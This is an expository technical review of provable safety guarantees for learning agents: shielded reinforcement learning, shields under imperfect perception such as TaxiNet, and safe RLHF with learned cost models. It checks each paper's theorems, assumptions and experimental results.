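| Task | Cost limit | ProSh during training |
|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 10 | below the limit throughout |
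| Hopper (hopping) | 10 | below the limit throughout |
| Point Circle | 10 | below the limit after a few steps |
| Car Circle | 10 | below the limit after a few steps |
| Point Goal | 5 | below the limit on average, but classed as unsafe |
| Car Goal | 5 | above the limit if the standard deviation is included |

These are good results for a method that starts with no knowledge of its environment. Most of the five competing algorithms exceeded the limits by more than ProSh did. The exception, PPO-Saute, was safe in both Goal tasks and in Hopper. It earned almost no reward in the Goal tasks, but more than ProSh in Hopper.

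The paper doesn't estimate D for any task, so the results can't show whether the theorem's bound was close to the limit. The theorem also doesn't cover the way the agent explored in the experiments, where random noise altered every action a little. A further theorem covers a different kind of exploration, in which a small share of actions are random and unshielded, but at the discount used, a share of 1% already adds about 134 to the bound.

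Two printed formulas also favor lower values when they should favor higher ones. The training target gives 75% of the weight to the lower of two critics' estimates and the rest to their average, so it uses 1.125 when the two cost estimates are 1 and 2. This rule comes from reward critics, for which the lower estimate is the cautious one, but these critics estimate cost. The second formula, for the shield's implementation, takes the smaller of y and the critic's estimate, although the shield's definition takes the larger. That may be a misprint, but if the code does the same, it breaks a premise of the theorem.

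### From discounted cost to probability of failure

Even a tight bound on discounted cost is not yet a bound on the probability of failure. Suppose failure costs 1 and ends the run. A failure at step t then contributes γ^t to the discounted cost, and if it happens by step H, it contributes at least γ^H. Averaging over runs gives

> P(failure by step H) ≤ discounted cost / γ^H.

The division by γ^H can be expensive. It multiplies the discounted cost by these factors:

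| Steps | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 152 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 150 |

A discounted cost of 1% at γ = 0.99 guarantees at most a 2.7% chance of failure over 100 steps, but it guarantees nothing over 500 steps because the bound exceeds 100%. The 500-step bound multiplies the discounted cost by about 150. This factor is larger than the 30 calculated earlier for the humanoid robot because here every failure might come at the last step.

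A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this penalty but increases the slack 2D/(1 − γ). The best compromise for the slack is γ = H/(H + 1), which gives

> P(failure by step H) ≤ e × x₀ + 2e(H + 1)D,

where e is about 2.72. The effect of the critic's error therefore grows in proportion to the horizon, as it did for a classifier's miss rate and a world model's error. For the warehouse robot's 10,000 decisions, the second term stays below 1% only if the critic is never wrong by more than about one part in five million.

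Discounting makes both failure and success look less likely than they are. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding danger. An ordinary discounted estimate of that probability is too cautious, and a compensation factor removes much of the excess caution.

### A critic that overestimates danger on purpose

If underestimates are the dangerous errors, a designer can bias the critic the other way. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, added a term to the training objective that raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. The agent carries out an action only if its estimate is below a threshold, and otherwise draws another one from the policy. Their Theorem 1 states that after each policy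 update, with probability at least 1 − ω,

> V ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ)².

V is the updated policy's probability of failure, and χ is the permitted probability. The sampling error in the previous policy's measured failure rate, ζ, is at most C′√(log(1/ω))/N for N samples and some constant C′. δ limits how far one update may move the policy, measured by KL divergence.

The other two symbols refer to the advantage, which is how much more dangerous an action is than the previous policy's average action. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the advantage. ε_C is the new policy's largest true average advantage in any state, in absolute value. A larger Δ lowers the bound, so the critic's deliberate overestimation strengthens the guarantee.

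The theorem assumes that each update solves its constrained optimisation problem, that the actions pass the threshold check, and that Δ is positive. In practice, the agent can take an action that fails the check, because after 100 unsuccessful draws it takes the one with the lowest estimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

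With their settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400 × ε_C. They can only guarantee in advance that ε_C is at most 2, which makes the term as large as 2,800 in a bound on a probability. Under their proof, Δ must exceed about 28 to cancel that, but it can't exceed 2 because they cap the critic's estimates at 1. The true ε_C may be much smaller, but if Δ doesn't offset any of the term, ε_C must be below 0.000007 to bring the term under 1%. They don't report ε_C or Δ.

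The proof also uses an inequality from work on discounted costs, but the theorem describes V as an undiscounted probability of failure. Converting the discounted bound to an undiscounted one would multiply it by up to 152 over the paper's 500-step episodes.

In simulated tasks that included steering a car around traps and teaching a four-legged robot to walk, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted failure rate to zero, the agents still failed quite often at first, which the researchers attribute to the critic's approximation error. The theory requires the weight of the conservative term to exceed a certain value, but varying the weight between 0.05 and 5 made little difference. The experiments therefore support the method but do not test the theorem's explanation of why it is safe.

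### Asking a person where the classifiers disagree

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, use yes-or-no answers about safety instead of estimates of future cost. In their example, a cleaning robot must not roll off a staircase or over electrical cords. Between episodes, the robot can ask its owner whether a particular action was safe in a state it has seen.

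The algorithm, SABRE, starts with a class of candidate classifiers and discards every candidate that contradicts a safety label it receives. The robot takes an action only if all the remaining candidates classify it as safe, or if a policy known to be safe, such as standing still, chooses it. To learn faster, SABRE sends the robot along safe routes to states where the candidates disagree and requests labels there.

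Suppose each candidate classifies moving forward as safe beyond some distance from the stairs, and the owner has called 50 cm safe and 10 cm unsafe. The candidates that fit these answers differ on the distances in between, so the robot stays at least 50 cm away until further answers narrow the gap.

The robot is guaranteed with certainty never to take an unsafe action, during training or afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy also earns an expected reward within ε of the best safe policy's, but this reward guarantee needs further assumptions about the environment and the learning algorithm. The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, whereas the number of episodes grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

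Certainty is possible because the SABRE theorem assumes that a perfect classifier is among the candidates and that the owner's answers are always correct. If a cord lies 80 cm from the stairs, no candidate based on distance to the stairs can represent the danger. They all classify moving forward there as safe, so the robot drives over the cord without asking the owner. A small error in a world model weakens its bound only slightly, but the SABRE theorem gives no guarantee if even the best candidate is wrong once in a million cases. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence on a perfect candidate a major limitation.

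The SABRE experiment used a small artificial task with five steps per episode and a class of linear classifiers. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions and requested labels for only about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. However, the designers of an artificial task can make sure that the class contains the true rule, which an owner with a real staircase can't do.

### Can anyone measure the largest error?

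None of the three papers measured its critic's or classifier's largest error. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which D tends to zero, such as unlimited exploration of a finite environment or an ever-growing dataset. These conditions describe what training may eventually achieve, but they don't give the value of D for a particular critic at a given point in training.

D is also hard to measure in principle, because it compares the critic with the lowest cost that any policy could achieve. Test runs show the cost of one policy, which can't be lower than that. If the runs' cost is lower than the critic's estimate, the critic was too pessimistic. If it is higher, either the critic was too optimistic or the tested policy was poor, so the runs can't prove that the critic was too optimistic, which is the dangerous error. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing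 each critic with its own current policy, but they measured averages. Even 10,000 random test cases without a large error would show only that such errors occur in less than about 0.03% of similar cases, and a policy trained to maximize reward may reach those cases more often than random testing does.

The proof of ProSh's theorem needs less than D. The agent can exceed its budget only when Q(s, a) is lower than the immediate cost plus γ times the lowest estimate in the next state. If this shortfall is never more than u on average over the possible next states, the slack is u/(1 − γ), and engineers can check the shortfall without knowing the best policy. The shortfall can also be averaged over the policy's own runs, with step t weighted by γ^t. But engineers could measure the policy's cost directly from those runs, so they wouldn't need the theorem for that policy, and they would need new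 runs for another policy.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar measurements on runs unlike those in training. Its shield uses the highest estimate from several critics. The paper describes this as a heuristic for reducing the shortfall.

A small training error is weak evidence that the critic is accurate. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. For example, if every estimate is too low by 1, the two sides differ by only 0.01 at γ = 0.99. With a finite dataset, infinitely many wrong critics can satisfy the equation exactly.

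To cover every state, engineers have to replace sampling with proof. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses a solver that searches for any point where a learned value function violates its equation by more than a set tolerance. If the solver finds one, training resumes around that point. If it proves that none exists, the tolerance holds over the whole domain. This takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) calls exact verification of such an equation "almost impossible" for a neural network, so it checks weaker conditions that are still enough to establish a safe region. Both methods start from known equations of motion, whereas ProSh was designed to work without them.

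## What is guaranteed when the monitor can misread the current state?

A shield with correct rules can still let the warehouse robot hit a shelf if it has the wrong position for the robot. Suppose the shield forbids turning within a metre of a shelf. If the camera system places the robot two metres away when it is actually within one, the shield will allow the turn. Most of the bounds so far assume the current state is known correctly, so they don't cover this error.

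### From misread images to a probability of failure

Engineers describe perception errors with a confusion matrix. It has a row for each true state and a column for each reading, and each entry is the number of times the perception system gave that reading in that state. Dividing an entry by its row total estimates P(o | s), the probability of reading o when the true state is s.

Much of the research uses TaxiNet, a neural network from Boeing that looks at a camera image and estimates how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway and at what angle it is pointing. Researchers sort the distances into five ranges and the angles into three, which gives 15 states. A sixteenth state stands for failure, when the aircraft has strayed or turned too far. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, compared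 TaxiNet's readings in bright and dark images. Here is part of the row for an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead:

| Light | Read correctly | Read as turned one way | Read as turned the other way | Read as off the centreline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 964 | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Dark | 499 | 621 | 14 | 13 |

Among these readings, TaxiNet makes the most common mistake in 4% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. A controller that corrects for the nonexistent turn will steer an aligned aircraft off course at the same rates.

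The same reasoning works for every state. The probability of a steering command is the sum of the probabilities of all the readings that trigger it, and the equations of motion give the next state for each command. The result is a table of transition probabilities that accounts for perception errors. Standard software can use this table to calculate the probability of failure over any horizon. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applied this method to TaxiNet. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* applied it to a car passing a pedestrian, and calculated how the probability of meeting the safety requirements changes with the quality of the classifier.

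### A shield that keeps a set of beliefs

These analyses estimate the risk of a fixed controller before deployment. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the confusion matrix in a shield that works during the run. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the agent receives readings instead of the true state.

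Their shield starts from a list of rules for an agent with perfect perception. In each true state, the rules permit the actions that lead into a chosen set of safe states with probability at least c. Since the shield doesn't know the true state, it works with beliefs. A belief assigns a probability to every state, given the readings and actions so far. The method has five steps:

1. Before the run, the designer computes an exact binomial interval for every entry of the confusion matrix.
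2. During the run, the shield keeps a set of beliefs instead of a single one.
3. After each action, it updates the beliefs with the known dynamics.
4. After each reading, it applies Bayes' rule. Because the chance that a state produces the reading can lie anywhere in its interval, one old belief leads to many new ones.
5. For each action, it finds the belief under which the rules are least likely to permit the action in the true state. If that probability is at least b, the action passes.

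The exact set of beliefs in step 4 quickly becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield encloses it in a box, which records only the lowest and highest probability of each state. The box can include beliefs that the history rules out, but this can only make the shield more cautious.

Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states that never change. At first, the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Then a reading arrives that state 1 produces with probability 0.7 to 0.9 and state 2 with probability 0.2 to 0.4. The new probability of state 1 is lowest when it started low and the reading is weak evidence, and highest in the opposite case:

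> lowest = (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538
>
> highest = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871

If an action is safe only in state 1, it passes at b = 0.5 but not at b = 0.6. A shield that used the middle of every range would calculate a single probability of 0.727 and let the action through even at b = 0.7.

A second identical reading raises the lowest probability to 0.67, and six in a row raise it to 0.95. But this calculation, like the shield's model, treats each reading as independent evidence. If one reflection on the floor causes all six, they provide little more evidence than a single reading.

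### The two probabilities in the theorem

The main theorem combines a confidence level with a probability of staying safe:

> With confidence at least λ, the system stays in the safe set for H steps with probability at least (b × c)^H.

The confidence λ is the probability of drawing test images for which every interval contains the true value. By the union bound, λ is at least 1 minus the sum of each interval's chance of being wrong. TaxiNet's matrix has 16 × 16 = 256 entries, so 95% confidence in the whole matrix allows each interval only a 0.02% chance of error. This makes the intervals nearly twice as wide as ordinary 95% intervals. Scarbro and Mangal give a 5% significance level for their experiments but don't specify whether it applies to each interval or to all of them together. If it applies to each, the chances of error add up to 1,280%, and the union bound's lower limit on λ falls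 below zero, so it guarantees no confidence.

At each step, the rules permit the chosen action in the true state with probability at least b, and a permitted action keeps the system safe with probability at least c. The probability that the system stays safe for a whole run of H steps is then at least (b × c)^H. For b = 0.95, c = 1 and H = 20, this bound is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If c were 0.99, it would be about 29%.

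The proof has a gap, because it doesn't distinguish runs that have always been safe from runs that left the safe set and could return. Take b = 0.5 and c = 1, and suppose the robot is equally likely to be in lane A or lane B and its readings don't distinguish the two. Moving left is safe from A but takes the robot out of the safe set from B. The rules permit the move in one of two equally likely states, so it passes. Moving right next would bring the robot back if it started in B but take it out if it started in A. This passes too, because the rules permit any action that leads into the safe set, even from outside it. After these two steps, every run has left the safe set, yet the theorem puts the probability of staying inside at 25% or more. The theorem does hold if leaving the safe set is permanent and the rules permit nothing outside it, as when a failure ends the run.

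A more useful guarantee would need a much higher b, at least 0.9995 for 99% safety over 20 steps with c = 1. Suppose two states are equally likely, one always produces the current reading, and the other produced it in none of n test images. At the confidence level needed for 256 entries, the upper limit on the probability of that misreading is about 9.2/n, so a single reading can reduce the wrong state's probability below 0.0005 only if n is at least about 18,000. The TaxiNet rows that Watson and colleagues print contain between 240 and 1,150 images each. A series of readings could reduce the probability enough, but only if their errors are independent.

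### Certificates and observed safety

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield in simulation on four tasks:

| Task | States | Readings | Steps per run | Source of the confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (follow the centreline) | 16 | 16 | 20 | real TaxiNet data |
| Obstacle (cross a grid with obstacles) | 50 | 3 | 25 | synthetic |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 82 | 82 | 15 | a network trained for the experiment |
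| Refuel (cross a grid without running out of fuel) | 344 | 29 | 30 | synthetic |

Scarbro and Mangal made the synthetic matrices by specifying how readings depend on states and adding noise, so the resulting intervals don't measure the error of any real perception system. In all four tasks, they assume the dynamics are exact and set c = 1. This is correct for the finite model, but CartPole's model divides each of the four variables describing the cart and pole into only three ranges, and no real pole follows such a model exactly. They note that a continuous system would need an additional error term, which they leave to other work.

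In every run, a policy trained by reinforcement learning proposed actions based on the last ten readings and actions. If the shield blocked a proposal, it substituted a random action that passed the check. If no action passed, the run ended and counted as stuck. Each condition had 200 runs. Under "uniform" perception, each run used a confusion matrix drawn at random from within the intervals. Under "adversarial" perception, an optimiser searched the intervals for a single matrix that caused many failures. The true matrix always lay inside the intervals, so the experiments could not test the error premise.

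For the two tasks in which the interval shield was fast enough to run, the results were:

| Task | b | Guaranteed safety | Runs without failure, uniform | Runs without failure, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 0.85 | 3.9% | 56.5% | 65.0% |
| TaxiNet | 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% | 66.5% |
| TaxiNet | 0.95 | 35.8% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| Obstacle | 0.85 | 1.7% | 88% | 82% |
| Obstacle | 0.90 | 7.2% | 88% | 90% |
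| Obstacle | 0.95 | 27.7% | 94% | 92% |

The observed rates are above the guaranteed ones in all twelve cases, usually by a wide margin. One reason is that the theorem assumes the worst belief at every step and counts every action that breaks the rules as a failure, although many such actions do no immediate harm. The box adds more caution. Compared with a large sample of beliefs, it lowered an action's worst-case score in TaxiNet by an average of about 5 percentage points, which is as much as the whole risk permitted at b = 0.95.

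Even so, a simulated aircraft that fails in a quarter to nearly half of its 20-step runs is not safe by ordinary standards. The theorem's guarantee is weak enough to allow these failure rates.

The adversarial results also don't show the true worst case. In three of the six comparisons, the system failed less often with the adversarial matrix than with random ones. The optimiser evaluated each candidate matrix on only five runs, which is too few to identify the worst one reliably.

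### Why stuck runs have to be counted

In the last table, stuck runs count as runs without failure. In Obstacle at b = 0.95, 94% of uniform runs avoided failure, but 81% got stuck and only about 14% reached the end.

Scarbro and Mangal therefore report both rates, and compare the interval shield with several others. The single-belief shield uses the best estimate of each matrix entry and keeps one belief. The latest-reading shield ignores the history. A sampling version of the interval shield tracks 500 sampled beliefs instead of a box. It is faster, but it can overlook the worst belief and has no guarantee. The table gives each shield's results at the threshold with the fewest failures:

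| Task | Shield | Failed / stuck, uniform | Failed / stuck, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Interval | 25.5% / 21.5% | 27% / 34.5% |
| TaxiNet | Single belief | 35.5% / 15.5% | 37.5% / 14% |
| TaxiNet | Latest reading | 8.5% / 91.5% | 8.5% / 91.5% |
| Obstacle | Interval | 5.5% / 80.5% | 7.5% / 78.5% |
| Obstacle | Single belief | 16% / 52.5% | 12% / 56.5% |
| Obstacle | Latest reading | 1% / 99% | 2% / 98% |
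| CartPole | Single belief | 1.5% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| Refuel | Single belief | 0% / 84% | 0% / 58.5% |
| Refuel | Sampled beliefs | 0% / 100% | 0% / 89% |

Judged by failure rate alone, the latest-reading shield would be the best choice in TaxiNet and Obstacle, but it never completed a run in either. In CartPole, the readings nearly identify the state, and all the shields do about equally well. In Refuel, the readings don't show whether the agent is about to crash or run out of fuel, so the more cautious shields block almost every action. The latest-reading shield, at a lower threshold, completed 97% of its uniform runs there and failed in the other 3%, while the single-belief shield had no failures but got stuck in 84% of runs. Which result is better depends on how serious it is to get stuck. It is less serious for a warehouse robot, which can stop and call for help, than for a drone in the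 air, which has to keep choosing actions.

The theorem assumes that some action always passes the check, so it doesn't cover what happens after a run gets stuck. The experiments also stop at that point. If a stuck aircraft had to keep moving, some of those runs would presumably end in failure.

The interval shield's advantage over the single-belief shield is less certain than the table suggests. The table reports the result for the best of nine thresholds for each shield, which favours lucky results. In a separate TaxiNet experiment that also varied the width of the intervals, the best adversarial results at b = 0.9 were 27% failed and 19.5% stuck for the interval shield, against 29.5% failed and 0.5% stuck for the single-belief shield. None of the comparisons includes the policy without a shield, so they don't show how much any shield improved safety.

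The interval shield is also slow. In TaxiNet, each check took 83 milliseconds on average, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield. The warehouse robot has a tenth of a second per decision, so an 83-millisecond check would just fit, but TaxiNet has only 16 states. The method was impractical in CartPole, which has 82.

### The conformal shield

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier shield that represents uncertainty as a set of possible states, without assigning them probabilities. It uses conformal prediction to make the perception network output a set that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if the rules permit it in every state in the set. If the set includes both one metre and two metres from the shelf, the robot may turn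 only if turning is safe at both distances. This method requires no belief updates and no model of how readings arise.

Scarbro and colleagues discuss a local guarantee for a single action and a global one for the whole run. The local guarantee would be that, with the chosen probability, some policy could still keep the risk over the next n steps below a limit p after the action, assuming perfect perception from then on. They present this local guarantee as a goal and do not prove it. The proof would be straightforward if the calibration images came from the same distribution as the images in shielded runs, but the calibration images come from a system without the shield, and the shield changes which states the system visits. Collecting new images with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating might fix this, but they leave that to future work.

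They do prove a global guarantee, but only for perfect perception. If the initial state is safe and the system never gets stuck, the probability of failure within H steps is at most

> 1 − (1 − p)^H.

If some policy could keep the risk below p after an action, then the action itself can lead directly to failure with probability at most p. At the strictest setting in the experiments, p = 10%, the bound on the probability of failure within 30 steps is 96%. The theorem cannot be extended to imperfect perception by multiplying each step's probability of safety by the probability that the set contains the true state, because the second probability is only an average over the calibration images.

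For their tests, Scarbro and colleagues trained a network on images from a simulated robot on a taxiway. They had 5,500 images and used 15% of them for calibration. Choosing a higher probability made the sets larger, which reduced failures but caused more runs to get stuck.

Scarbro and Mangal later compared this shield with theirs, using the simulated network's errors in place of the real TaxiNet data. Under uniform perception, the results were as follows, with the last column calculated from the others:

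| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished | Failed, as a share of runs that didn't get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% | 86% |
| Conformal, 95% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Interval | 32% | 46% | 22% | 59% |
| Single belief | 47% | 15% | 38% | 55% |

The conformal shield at 99.5% has the lowest failure rate only because it stops most runs early. The simple single-belief shield finished the most runs, including under adversarial perception, where it finished 41% and the interval shield finished 20%. (The caption gives 200 runs per entry, but the printed margins of error for the interval and single-belief shields correspond to 100.) The comparison assumes that the images in use resemble the calibration images, so it does not test the interval method's main theoretical advantage, which concerns changes of policy.

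### A new policy and a new environment

Suppose the warehouse robot's perception system misreads 0.1% of images in open aisles and 20% near the glass partition. If the robot's policy keeps it near the glass 1% of the time, the overall error rate is 0.3%. If retraining the policy raises that share to 50%, the overall rate rises to 10%, although the perception system is no less accurate in either place. An average guarantee from conformal prediction would no longer apply, but both rows of the confusion matrix would still be correct. This is why Scarbro and Mangal base their guarantee on error rates for each state.

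The advantage depends on how finely the states divide the world. TaxiNet's model has only five ranges of distance from the centreline. If a new policy keeps the aircraft near the edge of a range and the old one kept it in the middle, the images change but the state doesn't, and the error rate for that state can change too. A robot that drives faster may get blurred images in every state. The matrix remains valid under a new policy only if the state includes everything about the agent's behaviour that affects the images.

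A change in the environment alters the rows themselves. Watson and colleagues calculated the probability that the aircraft fails within 40 steps if it starts out aligned with a probability of at least 90%. They kept the network, controller and dynamics the same and varied only the light:

| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
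| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Light drawn at random at every step | Light drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the effect of putting all the images into one matrix, as earlier work did. The resulting 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. These figures use the observed frequencies from real TaxiNet images, with no margin for sampling error.

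The interval shield's TaxiNet data come from that earlier work, which didn't separate bright images from dark ones. Combining the two rows at the start of this section gives a correct-reading rate of 66%. Even when widened to give 95% confidence in the whole matrix, the interval runs only from about 63% to 70%. The actual rate is 91% in bright light and 44% in the dark, so the error premise would be false in both.

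Scarbro and Mangal write that the intervals make the model more robust to changes in the error rates after deployment. This is true only of small changes, because the width of an interval depends on the number of test images, not on how much the light may vary. Collecting more images in the same conditions narrows the intervals, so they cover only smaller changes in the error rates. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the field, whose guarantees often depend on rigid assumptions such as a single known distribution of errors.

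If the designer knows which conditions can occur, a separate matrix for each one helps. Watson and colleagues prove a rule for conditions that follow one another in an unknown order. Suppose that in every condition, the system fails during a block of steps with probability at most e, and if it survives, it meets the starting requirements for the next block. Then, whatever the order of the conditions, the system fails within k blocks with probability at most 1 − (1 − e)^k. Because e has to cover the worst condition, the bound rises quickly. For e = 15%, as in their small worked example, it reaches 80% after ten blocks. The rule also requires test images from every condition, and matrices for bright light and darkness don't provide an error rate for a snow-covered taxiway.

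## What is guaranteed when a learned model also decides what counts as harm?

When the warehouse robot hits a shelf, a sensor in its bumper can register the collision, so engineers can count collisions even if they don't know the monitor's miss rate. No sensor can register the harm when a language model explains how to launder money. Someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and people can't judge every answer that a training run produces. Developers therefore train a cost model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for harm. They often use the same cost model both to define the safety constraint during training and to check afterwards whether the language model met it.

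### The missing term

Let h be the true harm of an answer and c the cost model's score, on the same scale. For any answer, h is at most c plus the amount by which the score falls short of h. Averaging over the language model's answers gives

> E[h] ≤ E[c] + E[max(h − c, 0)].

The last term is the average underrating. An answer with a true harm of 0.9 and a score of 0.2 counts as 0.7 in this average, and an answer scored too high counts as 0. A theorem that limits E[c] therefore limits true harm only if the average underrating is also limited. That second limit has to hold for the answers the finished model gives, which may differ from those in the cost model's test set.

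The term is simpler when harm is yes-or-no and the assistant replaces every flagged answer with a refusal. The only harmful answers that remain are the unflagged ones, a share qm of all answers, as with the robot's collisions. Suppose 2% of an assistant's answers are harmful and the cost model misses 10% of those. Then 0.2% of all answers are harmful and reach users, which is 2,000 a day for an assistant that gives a million answers a day. If the assistant works as an agent and a harmful output at any of 50 steps counts as failure, the probability of failure is at most 10% by the union bound.

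Testing the assistant with the same cost model would not reveal the harmful answers it misses. The filter only passes answers that the cost model has classified as harmless, so the measured harm would be zero whatever the miss rate, even if the cost model never flagged anything.

### HC-RLHF and its held-out test

Many developers adapt language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and training steers the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. An extension called Safe RLHF collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm, and uses the first to train a reward model and the second to train a cost model. It is designed to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished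 model stays within that limit.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a guarantee. Their method, HC-RLHF, works like this:

1. It splits the prompts into a training set and a held-out safety set.
2. It trains the language model for high reward under a pessimistic constraint. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below a threshold τ, which is normally zero.
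3. The trained model answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. The method calculates an upper confidence limit on the average cost. If the limit is zero or less, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

The design follows the Seldonian framework, in which the user specifies a definition of unacceptable behaviour and a probability δ, and the algorithm may return an unacceptable solution with probability at most δ. For n held-out answers with average cost C̄ and standard deviation s, the upper limit in step 4 is

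> C̄ + t × s/√n,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution. With the 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1 of the main experiments, the margin is only 0.02 standard deviations. The margin in step 2 is much larger, at roughly half to one standard deviation, depending on whether the batch size in the formula counts one processor or all four. The extra margin makes up for training on the same prompts again and again.

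Theorem 4.2 amounts to this:

If the cost estimates are independent and normally distributed, then with probability at least 1 − δ, HC-RLHF does not return a model whose average cost exceeds τ.

The guarantee holds because HC-RLHF can return an unacceptable model only if the upper limit is below the true average, and a valid confidence limit is that low with probability at most δ. The normality assumption is minor, because the average of 4,000 scores is close to normal even if the scores are not. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a known range for the cost instead of normality.

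As printed, the test in step 4 compares the average cost with zero even when τ is lower. For τ = −4 it would pass a model with an average cost of −1, so the proof works only for τ = 0. Subtracting τ from each score fixes the test.

The probability 1 − δ also covers the whole procedure, including the cases in which it returns no model. Suppose 100 teams each train a candidate whose true average cost is just above the limit of zero. With δ = 0.1, the test rejects about 90 of them and passes about 10. The theorem holds, yet every model that passes is over the limit. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a 90% chance that a model is acceptable given that it passed.

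### An average can hide harmful answers

The theorem limits the average learned cost, which would not limit the share of harmful answers even if the cost model were perfect. The earlier inequality between the probability of failure and the expected number of unsafe steps relied on costs never being negative. HC-RLHF's costs can be negative, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones in the average. If 90% of answers score −2 and 10% score +10, the average is −0.8, and the model passes the test even though the cost model scores one answer in ten as very harmful.

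This didn't happen in the experiments, where the cost model scored 97% to 99% of the answers from HC-RLHF's models as safe. But the theorem would have allowed it. A developer who wants to limit the share of harmful answers could get a guarantee on that share from the same held-out answers, by counting those above the threshold and calculating an exact binomial interval.

### Where does zero lie?

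A second gap concerns the threshold itself. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, using the Bradley-Terry model. This model sets the probability that people judge answer A more harmful than answer B at

> 1 / (1 + e^−(c_A − c_B)).

If A scores 1 and B scores −1, the difference is 2 and the probability is 88%. If A scores 6 and B scores 4, the probability is still 88%. Adding 5 to every score therefore leaves every prediction unchanged, but it raises an average score of −1 to 4, so a model that passed the safety test now fails. Subtracting 5 could let a dangerous model pass. The shift can also differ between prompts, because people only compare answers to the same prompt.

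The comparisons alone don't set the zero point of the scores, so something else has to. Safe RLHF uses extra loss terms that push scores up for answers labeled harmful and down for answers labeled harmless. Chittepu and colleagues deliberately leave these terms out, and nothing else in their stated training objective ties zero to the boundary between safe and harmful. Its position presumably depends on details such as the network's starting weights. They don't report checking this threshold against human labels, so the error that matters most for their theorem is unmeasured.

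One remedy would be to score each answer relative to a standard refusal of the same prompt, since comparisons do determine differences in score. Another is to restore the labels, though this may not be enough. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, point out that k answers to a prompt yield k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. They construct an example with five answers, and so 5 labels and 10 comparisons, in which the comparisons push an answer labelled "safe" into the unsafe range merely because it is slightly worse than other safe answers.

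That error is a false alarm. Comparisons among harmful answers can likewise push the mildest of them below zero, which is dangerous because a harmful answer is then treated as safe. The strength of the effect depends on how much weight the developer gives the labels, so it is less inevitable than Pandit and colleagues suggest by calling it structural.

They also show that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. In one example, a user asks how a character in a book could pick a lock, and the assistant replies that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model gives this reply a harm score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe. A refusal to help someone obtain data from government databases scores 0.70, apparently because it contains the words "dangerous" and "unethical".

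### Thirty trials with the same judge

To test the theorem, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open language model, resampling 1,000 training prompts for each trial. No trial failed, which gives an exact 95% upper confidence limit of 9.5% on the failure rate. The permitted rate was 10%, so the result barely supports the theorem's figure. The limit assumes independent trials, but resamples of the same data are not fully independent.

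All 30 candidates also passed the safety test. The experiment therefore shows that the pessimistic constraint produces models with a low learned cost, but the safety test never had to reject a bad one. A trial counted as a failure if the average learned cost on a large held-out dataset was above zero, and that cost came from the same cost model that had supplied the constraint. If the cost model had failed to detect an entire category of harm, all 30 trials would still have counted as successes.

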